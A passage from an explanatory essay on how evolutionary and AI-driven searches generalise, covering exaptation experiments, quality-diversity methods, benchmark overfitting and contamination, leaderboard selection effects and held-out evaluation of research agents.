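Cheaper searches help much more if the company also notices workload changes quickly. If automation cut the cost of each search to $200, the break-even point would fall to about three days with immediate replacement, but only to about four months with a one-month delay. At that price, it would be worth spending more on monitoring the workload than on improving the search.

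Generality matters more when a rule is hard to replace. A company can update its scheduling software in a day, but a circuit stays the same for the life of the chip. As a compromise, Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing a rule's structure in hardware but leaving its constants adjustable, so that users can tune them for their own programs. A rule built into a public compiler also has to be fairly general, because people will use it on programs its designers have never seen.

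## How does something selected for one purpose become useful for another?

Something selected for one purpose can become useful for another because it already has abilities that nobody selected for, or because its parts are a good starting point for building something else. Most of the tests described so far changed the size, distribution or scale of a problem but kept its purpose. For example, the cache rule that moved from SPEC programs to Google's workloads was still used to manage a cache. The clearest experiments on a change of purpose come from simulated biology, where researchers control what selection rewards.

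### Abilities that nobody selected for

A bacterium uses a network of chemical reactions to turn food into the molecules it needs for growth. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, used a computer model to find out how often a network that can live on one food can also live on others. They had a catalogue of more than 5,000 known reactions and a list of 50 foods, such as glucose and acetate. For each food, they did the following:

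1. They started with the reaction network of the bacterium *E. coli*.
2. They added and removed reactions at random, and accepted a change only if the network could still make all the essential molecules from that one food.
3. They collected 500 of the resulting networks.
4. They calculated which of the other 49 foods each network could live on.

Of the 500 networks that had to live on glucose, 96% could also live on at least one other food, and the average was 4.86 other foods. Networks that had to live on acetate had the highest average, 9.75, while those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA, averaged only 0.1. Researchers outside the project told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the work was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes to evolution, at least in metabolism.

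The extra abilities arise because a network has to make the same essential molecules from any food, so many of its reactions are useful for several foods. Networks were more likely to be able to live on a second food if it was chemically similar to the first, and networks with more reactions could live on more foods.

Selection for a single goal can therefore produce several abilities. But Barve and Wagner's rule was pass or fail, and it didn't penalise reactions that a network could do without. A search for the highest score may remove such reactions. However, Barve and Wagner found that networks with high growth rates could live on even more foods, so good performance and extra abilities can go together.

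It is also debatable how new the purpose is. A network that uses acetate instead of glucose has a different input but the same output, which is more like a change in input distribution than a different task.

### Building on parts that already earned a reward

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied a larger change, in which code that did one job came to help with another. Their digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves, with occasional random errors, and competed for computing time. Programs that could perform certain logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones ran faster and so left more copies.

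The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, and they had to build every other function from it. The hardest was EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

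| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward.

Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, including 22 that it also needed for simpler functions. EQU appeared after a change to a single instruction. The change before that had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed this harmful change, EQU disappeared. A search that keeps only its top scorers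 would probably have discarded the ancestor with that change.

A single all-or-nothing goal gave these populations nothing to build on. One objection is that the researchers helped by rewarding functions that happen to be useful for EQU. The researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and their other experiments show that no particular simpler function, or pair of them, was necessary. But the results don't show that a single goal always fails. A program with one wrong bit out of 32 earned nothing, and an evaluator that gave partial credit might have led some populations to EQU.

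Rewarded steps also seem to help living bacteria evolve new abilities. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* describes a laboratory experiment in which *E. coli* that had evolved to use one new nutrient adapted much more easily to another.

### Goals that change but share parts

A user who doesn't know which simpler skills to reward can instead vary the goal. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon found that simulated circuits develop separate, reusable parts when the goal keeps switching between tasks with common sub-tasks. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, then tested whether such a history prepares circuits for goals they have never met. One of their goals was to compute

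(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Every 20 generations the goal could change slightly, for example by replacing one XOR with EQ, which is true if the inputs are the same. Other circuits evolved under one fixed goal. The runs lasted 100,000 generations.

Circuits that had evolved under changing goals usually needed one or two mutations to meet an earlier goal when it returned. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and 12 times as many generations to adapt to a similar switch.

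Parter and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of both kinds of circuit and gave them a new goal. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the circuits with a varied history took over in about 75% of runs. When one part was a function that had not been part of their earlier goals, such as AND, they took over in about 70%. When the goal was a random function, the two kinds were equally likely to take over. A varied history therefore helped with new goals only when they had the same overall structure as the old ones. In a second set of simulations, with folding RNA molecules, a varied history helped with new combinations but made no significant difference when one part was new.

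Circuits that are ready for new goals usually contain more gates than they need, and this readiness is easy to lose. When Parter and colleagues held the goal fixed and added a slight pressure for small circuits, their measure of readiness fell sharply within a few tens of generations.

This complicates the case for short programs, because code that seems unnecessary for one goal may make a program easier to adapt to the next. The effect depends on what the search simplifies, since having fewer gates may force a program's parts to merge, while having fewer connections may keep them separate. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes simulated neural networks, evolved to recognise patterns, that became tangled and slow to adapt when selected for performance alone. Adding a pressure for fewer connections produced networks with separate parts. *How evolution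 learns to generalise* likewise found that selection for sparse connections can improve generalisation, much as penalties on complexity do in machine learning.

### Searching for variety

Someone still has to choose the changing goals. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, has no goal and selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from behaviour already found. Suppose a simulated robot has to leave a maze, and a wall separates it from the exit. A search that scores robots by their distance from the exit will select those that drive up to the wall and stay there. To get out, a robot must first move away from the exit, which lowers its score. Novelty search rewards robots for ending up in new places, so once earlier robots have reached the dead ends, it selects robots that find other routes.

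The main objection is that large search spaces contain far too many new possibilities, nearly all of them useless. Lenski and colleagues calculate that their system allows about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of 50 instructions, while each population tried only tens of millions. A search for new programs could continue indefinitely without finding one that performs EQU.

Novelty search makes the search space smaller by comparing behaviour instead of code. If it records only the robot's final position on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, there are 10,000 outcomes to cover. But it still depends on a person to choose what counts as different, and that person has to know that position is what matters in a maze. If the search recorded every turn of the wheels, a robot could do something new each time without leaving the first corridor.

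Quality-diversity methods bring back the score but use it only to compare similar candidates. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced the standard method, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is a simulated soft robot made of small blocks, some of them rigid "bone". The method builds its archive as follows:

1. The user chooses features that should vary, here the number of blocks and the percentage of bone.
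2. The user divides each feature's range into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
3. The search picks a robot from the archive and changes it at random.
4. It measures the new robot's features, to find the right cell, and its performance.
5. It stores the new robot if that cell is empty or if the new robot performs better than the one already there.
6. It returns to step 3.

Suppose a large robot with little bone scores 8, and a change turns it into a small, bony robot that scores 3. A search for the single best robot would discard the new one, but MAP-Elites keeps it if the best small, bony robot so far scores 2. Later changes might turn one of its descendants into a large robot with little bone that scores 9 and replaces the original. *AI-GAs* (2019) calls such moves between cells goal switching and describes them as essential to the success of quality-diversity methods.

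All the robots in this archive still have the same purpose, because every cell uses the same measure of performance. The later Innovation Engines give each cell its own purpose. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) explains that in early versions, each cell was a category of a trained image classifier, and an image's score in that cell was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to the category.

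The best image so far in one category could therefore become an ancestor of the winner in another. For example, a round shape kept as the best attempt at a ball might later develop into the best clock. According to *AI-GAs*, this goal switching was essential for escaping dead ends in these experiments. But the classifier learned its categories from pictures that people had labelled, so people had in effect supplied the list of purposes. Building an Innovation Engine that needs no labelled data is still a goal.

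Some code-search systems also use MAP-Elites archives, but they usually score every cell with the same evaluator. For example, an archive of packing rules sorted by length would keep different kinds of rule, but the search would never test whether any of them could help cut parts from sheet metal.

### How much variety do language models supply?

An archive of programs can keep only what the language model proposes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured how varied these proposals are without selection. They gave a model a small program that steers an agent around a grid, asked it to change the program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program.

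They ran 150 such chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, combining 50 wordings of the request with three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures. Two programs count as having the same structure if they differ only in details, such as whether the agent turns left or right.

Four of the wordings received 30 more chains each. The table shows the average number of different programs and structures for three of them. The last row is for a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code.

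| Request or method | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Traditional random changes | about 270 | about 143 |

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and request only once, so this ranking is rough.

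These results don't show that random changes are better for finding useful programs. Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs, and much of the random variety may be worthless. The programs were also in a tiny special-purpose language, and selection might push a model away from the structures it usually produces. But if a model keeps returning to one structure, an archive has little new to store. Models may return to earlier structures in real searches too, since Pelleriti and colleagues found that many edits restored deleted lines. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running a chain without selection before a search, to find a request that produces enough variety.

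### Carrying lessons between searches

Most code searches make no use of what earlier searches found. *EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory that carries advice from one search to the next. After each search, a language model turns successful changes into general advice. The system extracted about 100 ideas per search and kept about 13. In later searches, it includes at most three relevant ideas in each request for a new program. To test transfer, Volkov and colleagues removed all advice that came from the benchmark under test.

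Final scores were on average 6.4% better with memory across nine groups of tasks, though for programs that run on graphics chips the gain ranged from nothing to 66%. In one case, the search with memory needed 20 times as many candidates as the search without it to reach the same score. On the kissing number problem in 12 dimensions, memory did not change the final result.

Some of the advice was reused on a very different task. When the system evolved prompts for checking factual claims, it used advice from arithmetic problems to spell out hidden relationships and verify them with concrete checks. Other transfers were between much more similar tasks. The memory contained lessons from packing 26 circles, and the rule about removing advice seems to have allowed the system to use them when it packed 32.

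A more detailed test on 32 circles shows how much the content of the advice matters. The best known sum of the radii is 2.937. Each row gives the results of five searches.

| Advice in the prompt | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.906 |
| Random ideas from the memory | 2.822 | 2.754 | 2.890 |
| Generic advice | 2.881 | 2.788 | 2.923 |
| Relevant ideas from the memory | 2.934 | 2.928 | 2.937 |

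The worst search with relevant ideas beat the best one with generic advice. But generic advice alone closed just over half of the gap between the average result without memory and the best known result, so comparing against searches given no advice exaggerates what the earlier searches contributed.

The ordinary searches may also have been weak. On 26 circles, they averaged 2.42 without memory and 2.56 with it, while the simple baselines that Gideoni and colleagues tested found packings of about 2.63 for $20. The models and budgets differed, but memory may help less when added to a search that is already good.

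Yang and colleagues reused whole programs instead of advice, starting new searches on the uncertainty inequality with programs from earlier searches on the same problem. They compared three ways of dividing the programs among islands. Grouping similar programs and sharing a few strong ones between groups helped when the best fifth of the programs had been removed, but the three methods differed little when all the programs were available. Every search started from the same pool and worked on the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether old programs beat a fresh start or help with a different problem. They have released a collection of programs from several tasks that others could use to find out.

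### Which reuses change the purpose?

People have also reused results that AI found, but many of these cases extend the original purpose instead of changing it.

| What was reused | Original purpose | Later use | New purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications | Multiply 4×4 complex matrices | Multiply matrices in other number systems | No |
| The idea behind FunSearch's packing rules | Pack lists with particular item sizes | Pack lists with other item sizes | No |
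| The main technique from the disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Disprove that conjecture | Disprove another conjecture | Yes |
| EvoMem's advice from arithmetic problems | Improve prompts for arithmetic | Improve prompts for checking claims | Yes |

In both changes of purpose, only an idea was reused on the new problem, not the finished solution. This makes sense because a finished program contains details that suit its old evaluator, such as FunSearch's fixed limits on leftover space. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, though, and only EvoMem's comes from evolutionary code search.

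### A test for useful reuse

A practical test of exaptation is to reuse the old material under a different evaluator and see whether it beats a fresh start at the same cost. To test whether a packing rule helps with cutting sheet metal, we could do the following:

1. Write an evaluator that measures how much metal a cutting program wastes.
2. Run several searches that start with the packing rule and several that start with a good ordinary cutting program.
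3. Run a further group with the ordinary program and some generic advice.
4. Give every search the same model and total budget, and compare the average waste on new orders.

Suppose the searches with the packing rule waste 6% of the metal and the fresh ones waste 8%. If the searches with generic advice also waste 6%, the packing rule had no special value, and its advantage over the fresh searches is not evidence of a successful exaptation.

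The budget should include the work of finding and adapting the old material. Volkov and colleagues measure speed by counting candidates, which leaves out that work. Their memory drew on 18 tasks, and turning one search into advice took about 9% as many tokens as the search itself.

Suppose a user runs one search on each of those tasks only to fill the memory, and every later search then costs a sixth as much as it would have without the memory. The user would need about 24 later searches to recover the expense. If the user wanted the 18 results anyway, the only extra cost would be writing the advice, which the savings from two later searches would cover.

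## Does a research field built around benchmarks lose reusable ideas?

A research field that relies on benchmarks works rather like a slow evolutionary search. Researchers propose methods, score them on shared tests, and build the next round of papers on the best scorers. A code search can easily store thousands of rejected programs, but a research idea usually stays in use only while somebody works on it, and that person needs a job, funding and publications. If all of these depend on benchmark scores, the field may drop an idea before anyone finds another use for it.

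Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, call this loss the exaptation tax. They want the field to keep benchmarks but use other standards as well. Benchmarks have made it much easier to compare methods since funders such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to promote them in the late 1980s.

### The exaptation-tax argument

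Their first premise is that an idea can find a new use only if it survives until then, even when it looks uncompetitive. For example, LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997 and attracted few citations for about a decade, but later powered voice assistants.

However, an idea can sometimes survive without people continuously working on it. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, has roots in 1960 work on flight paths, a 1970 thesis on rounding errors and a 1974 thesis motivated by political forecasting. If one of these had been lost, another could still have supplied much of the mathematics.

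The second premise is that when one criterion dominates, ideas that do badly on it do not survive. One reason is that new ideas have to compete with mature ones. Suppose an established method scored 60 when it was new, and years of tuning have raised it to 80. A new method that starts at 65 has a better first score, but in a published comparison it is 15 points behind. High scores also take a lot of computing power. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this favours large companies and pushes out people from fields such as neuroscience and physics, who might have combined ideas in unusual ways.

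The third premise is that the loss matters more for goals such as safety and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers). Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who marks the test, but people disagree about what makes a system safe or interpretable. Some reasonable definitions of fairness can't all be met at once. If researchers settle on one score too early, they may get better at the wrong thing and neglect work that would have produced a better definition.

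There is some evidence for this. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks and cites a finding that scores on safety benchmarks rise strongly with general capability. A higher safety score may therefore mean only that a model is more capable. But the contrast between the two kinds of goal is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. For example, researchers can plant a hidden rule in a model and check whether an interpretability tool finds it, which is a safety test with a right answer. The third premise is stronger for the parts of safety that researchers can't test this way.

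### Graphics processors and neural translation

Graphics processors (GPUs) are one of the paper's main examples of exaptation. Engineers designed them to draw images on a screen, which requires doing many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network involves the same kind of calculation, and GPUs made it practical to train much larger networks.

GPUs did change purpose, but this doesn't show that benchmarks suppress ideas. Their development never depended on machine-learning scores, because people were buying them for graphics. A benchmark also helped to reveal their new use when a network trained on GPUs won a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) describes the success of large GPU-trained networks as the key finding of ImageNet's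 early years. The example does support having several selection systems side by side, since one can fund something that is later needed in another.

Neural machine translation seems to fit the argument better. Researchers had tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical methods, which learn from counts of matching phrases, dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues argue only that benchmarks delayed neural translation, and concede that benchmark results eventually confirmed its value.

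Even the delay is hard to attribute to benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues say neural translation won once computing power, data and training methods had improved enough. If slow computers were the obstacle, the delay would have happened under any system of evaluation. To show that benchmarks caused part of it, Lotfi and colleagues would need evidence that a well-funded team could have built a competitive neural system years earlier with the computers of the time, and they offer none.

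Translation also provides a counterexample. Attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant words of a sentence, came out of translation research. It became the basis of today's language models, and AlphaFold2 uses an adapted form of it to predict the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit attention to a community of language researchers that had its own standards, but they also say that benchmarks governed translation at the time. A benchmark-driven subfield therefore produced one of the most widely reused ideas in AI. Having many different communities may have helped the field, whether or not each had a benchmark.

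### Two objections

One objection is that benchmark-driven research has been extremely successful. Lotfi and colleagues mention AlphaFold and GPT-4, and the AI proofs of 2026 are a more recent example. They reply that researchers used benchmarks to select among ideas that earlier researchers had already developed. Neural networks, for instance, survived two AI winters, periods of low funding and interest, because a few people kept working on them. They add that success at building capable systems doesn't show that the same approach will make systems safe.

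The second part of this reply is reasonable, but it depends on the third premise. The dates weaken the first part. The AI winters came in the 1970s and late 1980s, but by the paper's own chronology, shared benchmarks only began to spread in 1987, so at least the first winter happened without them. Fields with looser standards also abandon ideas, and the history of neural networks can't show whether benchmarks make this worse.

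Another objection is that nobody can observe a lost idea, so the claim may be impossible to refute. Every example in the paper is an idea that eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't identify the losses, and compare this to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also point out that narrowing itself is observable, citing a 2020 study of 110,000 AI papers in which Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics had stopped growing.

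This evidence makes the tax plausible but doesn't show that it is large. Lotfi and colleagues accept that computing costs, industry and agreement on methods that work may also have caused the narrowing. They also cite a study of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues (2026), but it concerns scientists' use of AI tools, which is a different possible cause. The comparison with extinct species is also imperfect, because anyone can still read a forgotten paper, although working code and the people who know how to use it disappear more easily.

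### Keeping more ideas alive

The paper's proposals would spread the risk. A conference could accept the top papers from several rankings, such as one for novelty and one for benchmark results, instead of combining all criteria into one. It could also choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality, and treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of an original idea. Funders could support exploratory work for a limited time and later check what came of it. Lotfi and colleagues also want conferences to reward research that criticises benchmarks.

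This resembles quality-diversity methods, which keep the best candidate of each kind, and Joel Lehman, who helped develop novelty search, is one of the paper's authors. The approach has the same weakness as those methods, because somebody has to decide which kinds of difference are worth keeping. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a neglected breakthrough from work that was rightly ignored.

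Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes the more specific standard that a paper should state an idea and the pattern it predicts in real models, then report an experiment designed to detect that pattern. For example, mixup trains an image classifier on blends of two pictures. If it works as intended, the classifier's output should change steadily as one picture fades into the other. A small team can check this without achieving the top score on any benchmark, and the result can show that the idea is wrong.

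Lotfi and colleagues argue that the proposals are worth trying because the field wastes some effort if they are wrong, but may avoid losing what it most needs if they are right. But one could say this about almost any neglected line of research, and accepting an exploratory paper leaves one less place for other papers. It is therefore easier to justify giving exploratory papers a small share of places than a large one.

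### Do benchmark gains survive a new test?

Years of work on the same test could also produce methods that suit only that test. The main evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, then tested models from about a decade of research. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

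| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet one, so models that had scored higher lost less. If researchers had been fitting their methods to the original test images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most attempts. Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of the images they had collected, ImageNet scores returned almost to their old level.

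*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides a broader check, using 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set, while a private part decides the final ranking. The study compared scores on the two parts and found little sign of overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points and was about as likely to favour either part.

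Five contests had larger gaps. One had not split its cases randomly, and the other four had very little independent test data, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a safe test set has at least 10,000 examples. This fits the large inflation Hu and Tang found in searches with 16 items. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents several contests with large gaps, but it chose them for that reason, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

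The Kaggle study shows that scores held up, but it does not show whether the winners stayed in first place. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse changes in rank because entries with nearly equal scores often swap places by chance.

In theory, much more overfitting than this is possible when each model can depend on earlier scores. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found one reason that much overfitting didn't happen. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. On average, this happened for 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made mistakes independently. Models that fail on the same images have fewer chances to overfit to different quirks of the test set.

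So the similarity that Lotfi and colleagues worry about may partly explain why benchmark rankings are reliable. A field that tried more unusual methods might find more reusable ideas, but it might also need larger test sets to avoid being fooled by methods that scored well by luck.

### Do the same methods win on other data?

New images from the same source test only the first level of transfer. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.96 after further training on the new data and 0.99 when their learned features were kept fixed. However, some common training techniques were narrow adaptations, because they raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the fixed features much less useful on other datasets.

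Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) created *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different. They chose 1,000 categories unrelated to ImageNet's and selected web images by their captions, with no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy was roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

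The results were less encouraging for specialised images. Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web. They tested 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as detecting eye disease and identifying animals in camera-trap photos. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a 10-point gain on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about half a point or less on four of the datasets, about 1 point on the camera-trap photos and 3 points on images of proteins in cells.

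Results on the four datasets still had room to improve. On the eye-disease images, larger pictures, extra data and more varied training examples helped when newer network designs did not. By then, more work on ImageNet designs was a poor way to improve eye screening, even though the designs transferred well to other web photos.

### Language-model benchmarks

Contamination is a bigger problem for language models than for image tests. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. This can change a ranking as well as raise scores. Suppose model A can answer 70% of unseen questions correctly and model B 72%. If A has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76% and appear better. Eriksson and colleagues list contamination among the recurring criticisms of benchmarks, but such a list doesn't measure how many points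 it adds to a typical score.

The best scores on many benchmarks also soon stop improving. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied records from 3,765 image and language benchmarks and had enough data to sort 1,079 score histories by shape. In 460 of them the best score rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. An idea behind one of those jumps could easily have looked unpromising during the flat period, though the curves don't show where the idea came from.

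The problem has grown since then. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues of 60 language-model benchmarks, which found that saturation is now the norm. Once the top models all score near the maximum, the small differences between them are mostly noise or reflect quirks of the test. Researchers usually respond by making a harder benchmark. Changing the goal from time to time helped simulated circuits to adapt, but a new benchmark changes the field's goal only if it tests different skills rather than just asking harder questions of the same kind.

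Some leaderboards have had problems with selection too. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

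LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that large companies get special treatment, and says any company can submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. It also attributes the difference between two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054, to ordinary noise, since the first had a margin of error of 27 points. But noise makes private testing misleading. If 27 equally good versions each had that margin of error, we would expect the highest-scoring one to land roughly 27 points above its true level. The excess would shrink as the published model collected new votes.

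Private testing can also lead to real improvement. In a reply on X to the study, the Arena's operators called it positive if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", The Decoder reports. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, and they describe this as a risk of overfitting. ArenaHard's questions resemble the Arena's, so the gain alone can't show whether the model became more useful elsewhere.

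Arena, as the site is now called, updated its policy in April 2026. Companies must confirm in writing that the version they test before release is the one they will publish. This ensures that the score belongs to the published model, but doesn't by itself correct for choosing the best of many versions.

Despite these problems, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicted each score as

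1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. This simple formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Deviations from the formula suggest some specialisation. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

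The close fit makes it unlikely that most progress consists of tricks for individual tests. But newer models are usually trained with more computing power and data, which raises many scores at once. The scores could rise together even if some of the work on each benchmark was useful only for that benchmark. If safety scores follow the same general trend, they are weak evidence about safety in particular.

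### Reliable rankings in a narrow field

The studies of new test sets and other datasets show whether methods that win on one benchmark also win elsewhere. Lotfi and colleagues ask whether methods that the field dropped would have become useful. Their worry and the studies' optimistic findings could both be correct. Suppose researchers develop only ten closely related methods out of 100 promising ones. Those ten might rank in the same order on every dataset, and we still wouldn't know whether any of the other 90 would have become useful.

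ImageNot comes closest to connecting the two questions. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that researchers might have made the same improvements if ImageNot had been the field's main benchmark. But all nine network designs they tested had already succeeded on ImageNet, so the experiment could not detect a design that ImageNet's users rejected but ImageNot's users would have kept.

A more direct test would take a random sample of methods that did poorly on benchmarks in, say, 2015, give them modern computers and as much tuning as the winners received, and try them on tasks that nobody was working on at the time. The sample should be random because choosing famous comebacks such as LSTM would guarantee a positive result. If the sampled methods often beat methods descended from the winners, the exaptation tax would be large. If they almost never did, the tax would probably be small for published ideas,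 but the test wouldn't cover ideas that researchers never pursued because they expected a low score.

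## How can an evaluation tell a general discovery from a narrow adaptation?

An evaluation can tell a general discovery from a narrow adaptation only if it includes cases where a narrow adaptation would fail. Which cases those are depends on the claim. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes a method that keeps training a language model on a single problem to find one excellent solution. There is no need to test that solution on other problems, but a claim that a scheduling rule will work in any factory needs a much wider test.

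The table lists seven designs, roughly in order of how far a good result reaches.

| Design | What a good result establishes | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test from the same source | The gain isn't luck on the scored cases | Cases that the search can't use | Anything the source never produces |
| Larger sizes and other distributions | The gain extends to the kinds of case tried | Choosing and building the cases | Kinds of case that nobody included |
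| Hidden tasks | A method works on problems the search never used | A working evaluator for every task | Tasks unlike any the designers know |
| Staged tests at growing scale | How the gain changes with scale | The largest runs | Problems that appear only beyond the last stage |
| Proof | A property holds in every case the theorem covers | An exact statement and a proof of it | Whatever the statement leaves out |
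| Trial in use | The gain survives real conditions | Time, and harm if the solution fails | Other users and later conditions |
| Reuse under another evaluator | The solution helps with a second purpose | A new evaluator and many more searches | Every purpose not tried |

### Choosing the winner with a separate test

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much performance drops when a search selects its final program by the same score it has been optimising. Their agents wrote programs for 22 past Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, a benchmark that awards medals according to where a program would have finished. During a 24-hour search, the agents had only validation scores, which their programs calculated from the training data. The researchers also had the hidden test scores, so they could work out the result of selecting the program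 with the best test score instead.

Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the four agents, this did as well as using test scores throughout the search, so nearly all of their loss from not using test scores came from the final choice. For the other two, which always built on the top-scoring program, it recovered more than 60% of that loss.

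These figures overstate what better selection could achieve, because choosing the highest test score has its own selection bias. The same bias affects the roughly 10% performance improvement from submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best of their test results.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) trace much of the loss to unreliable scoring. Their system divides the labelled data once, using 80% to train models, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program. Agents never see the labels in the two smaller parts, and a separate program scores their work. On 30 Kaggle contests, the agents beat an average of 71.8% of the other entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. When agents scored their own programs on splits they chose, the averages were 56.8% and 56.3%, so the extra two days brought no improvement.

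With the fixed scoring, a perfectly informed final choice would have gained only about 4 percentile points. We can't compare this directly with Toledo and colleagues' figure, because a small rise in rank can be enough to win a medal. But making the final choice with the data that had guided the search worked about as well as making it with data kept apart from the search, so the search can't have overfitted much. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the earlier losses on lucky splits and on bugs, such as evaluation code that gave a perfect score whatever the data. Their comparison changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether fixed splits, hidden answers or outside scoring helped most.

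AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 research tasks from Bespoke Labs, also uses separate scores for optimisation and evaluation. Agents optimise a validation score for 24 hours, and the benchmark measures how quickly a hidden test score improves.

### Using a private test more than once

If a team checks every new version on a private test, that test soon becomes part of the search. Two mechanisms allow repeated checks by limiting how much each check reveals.

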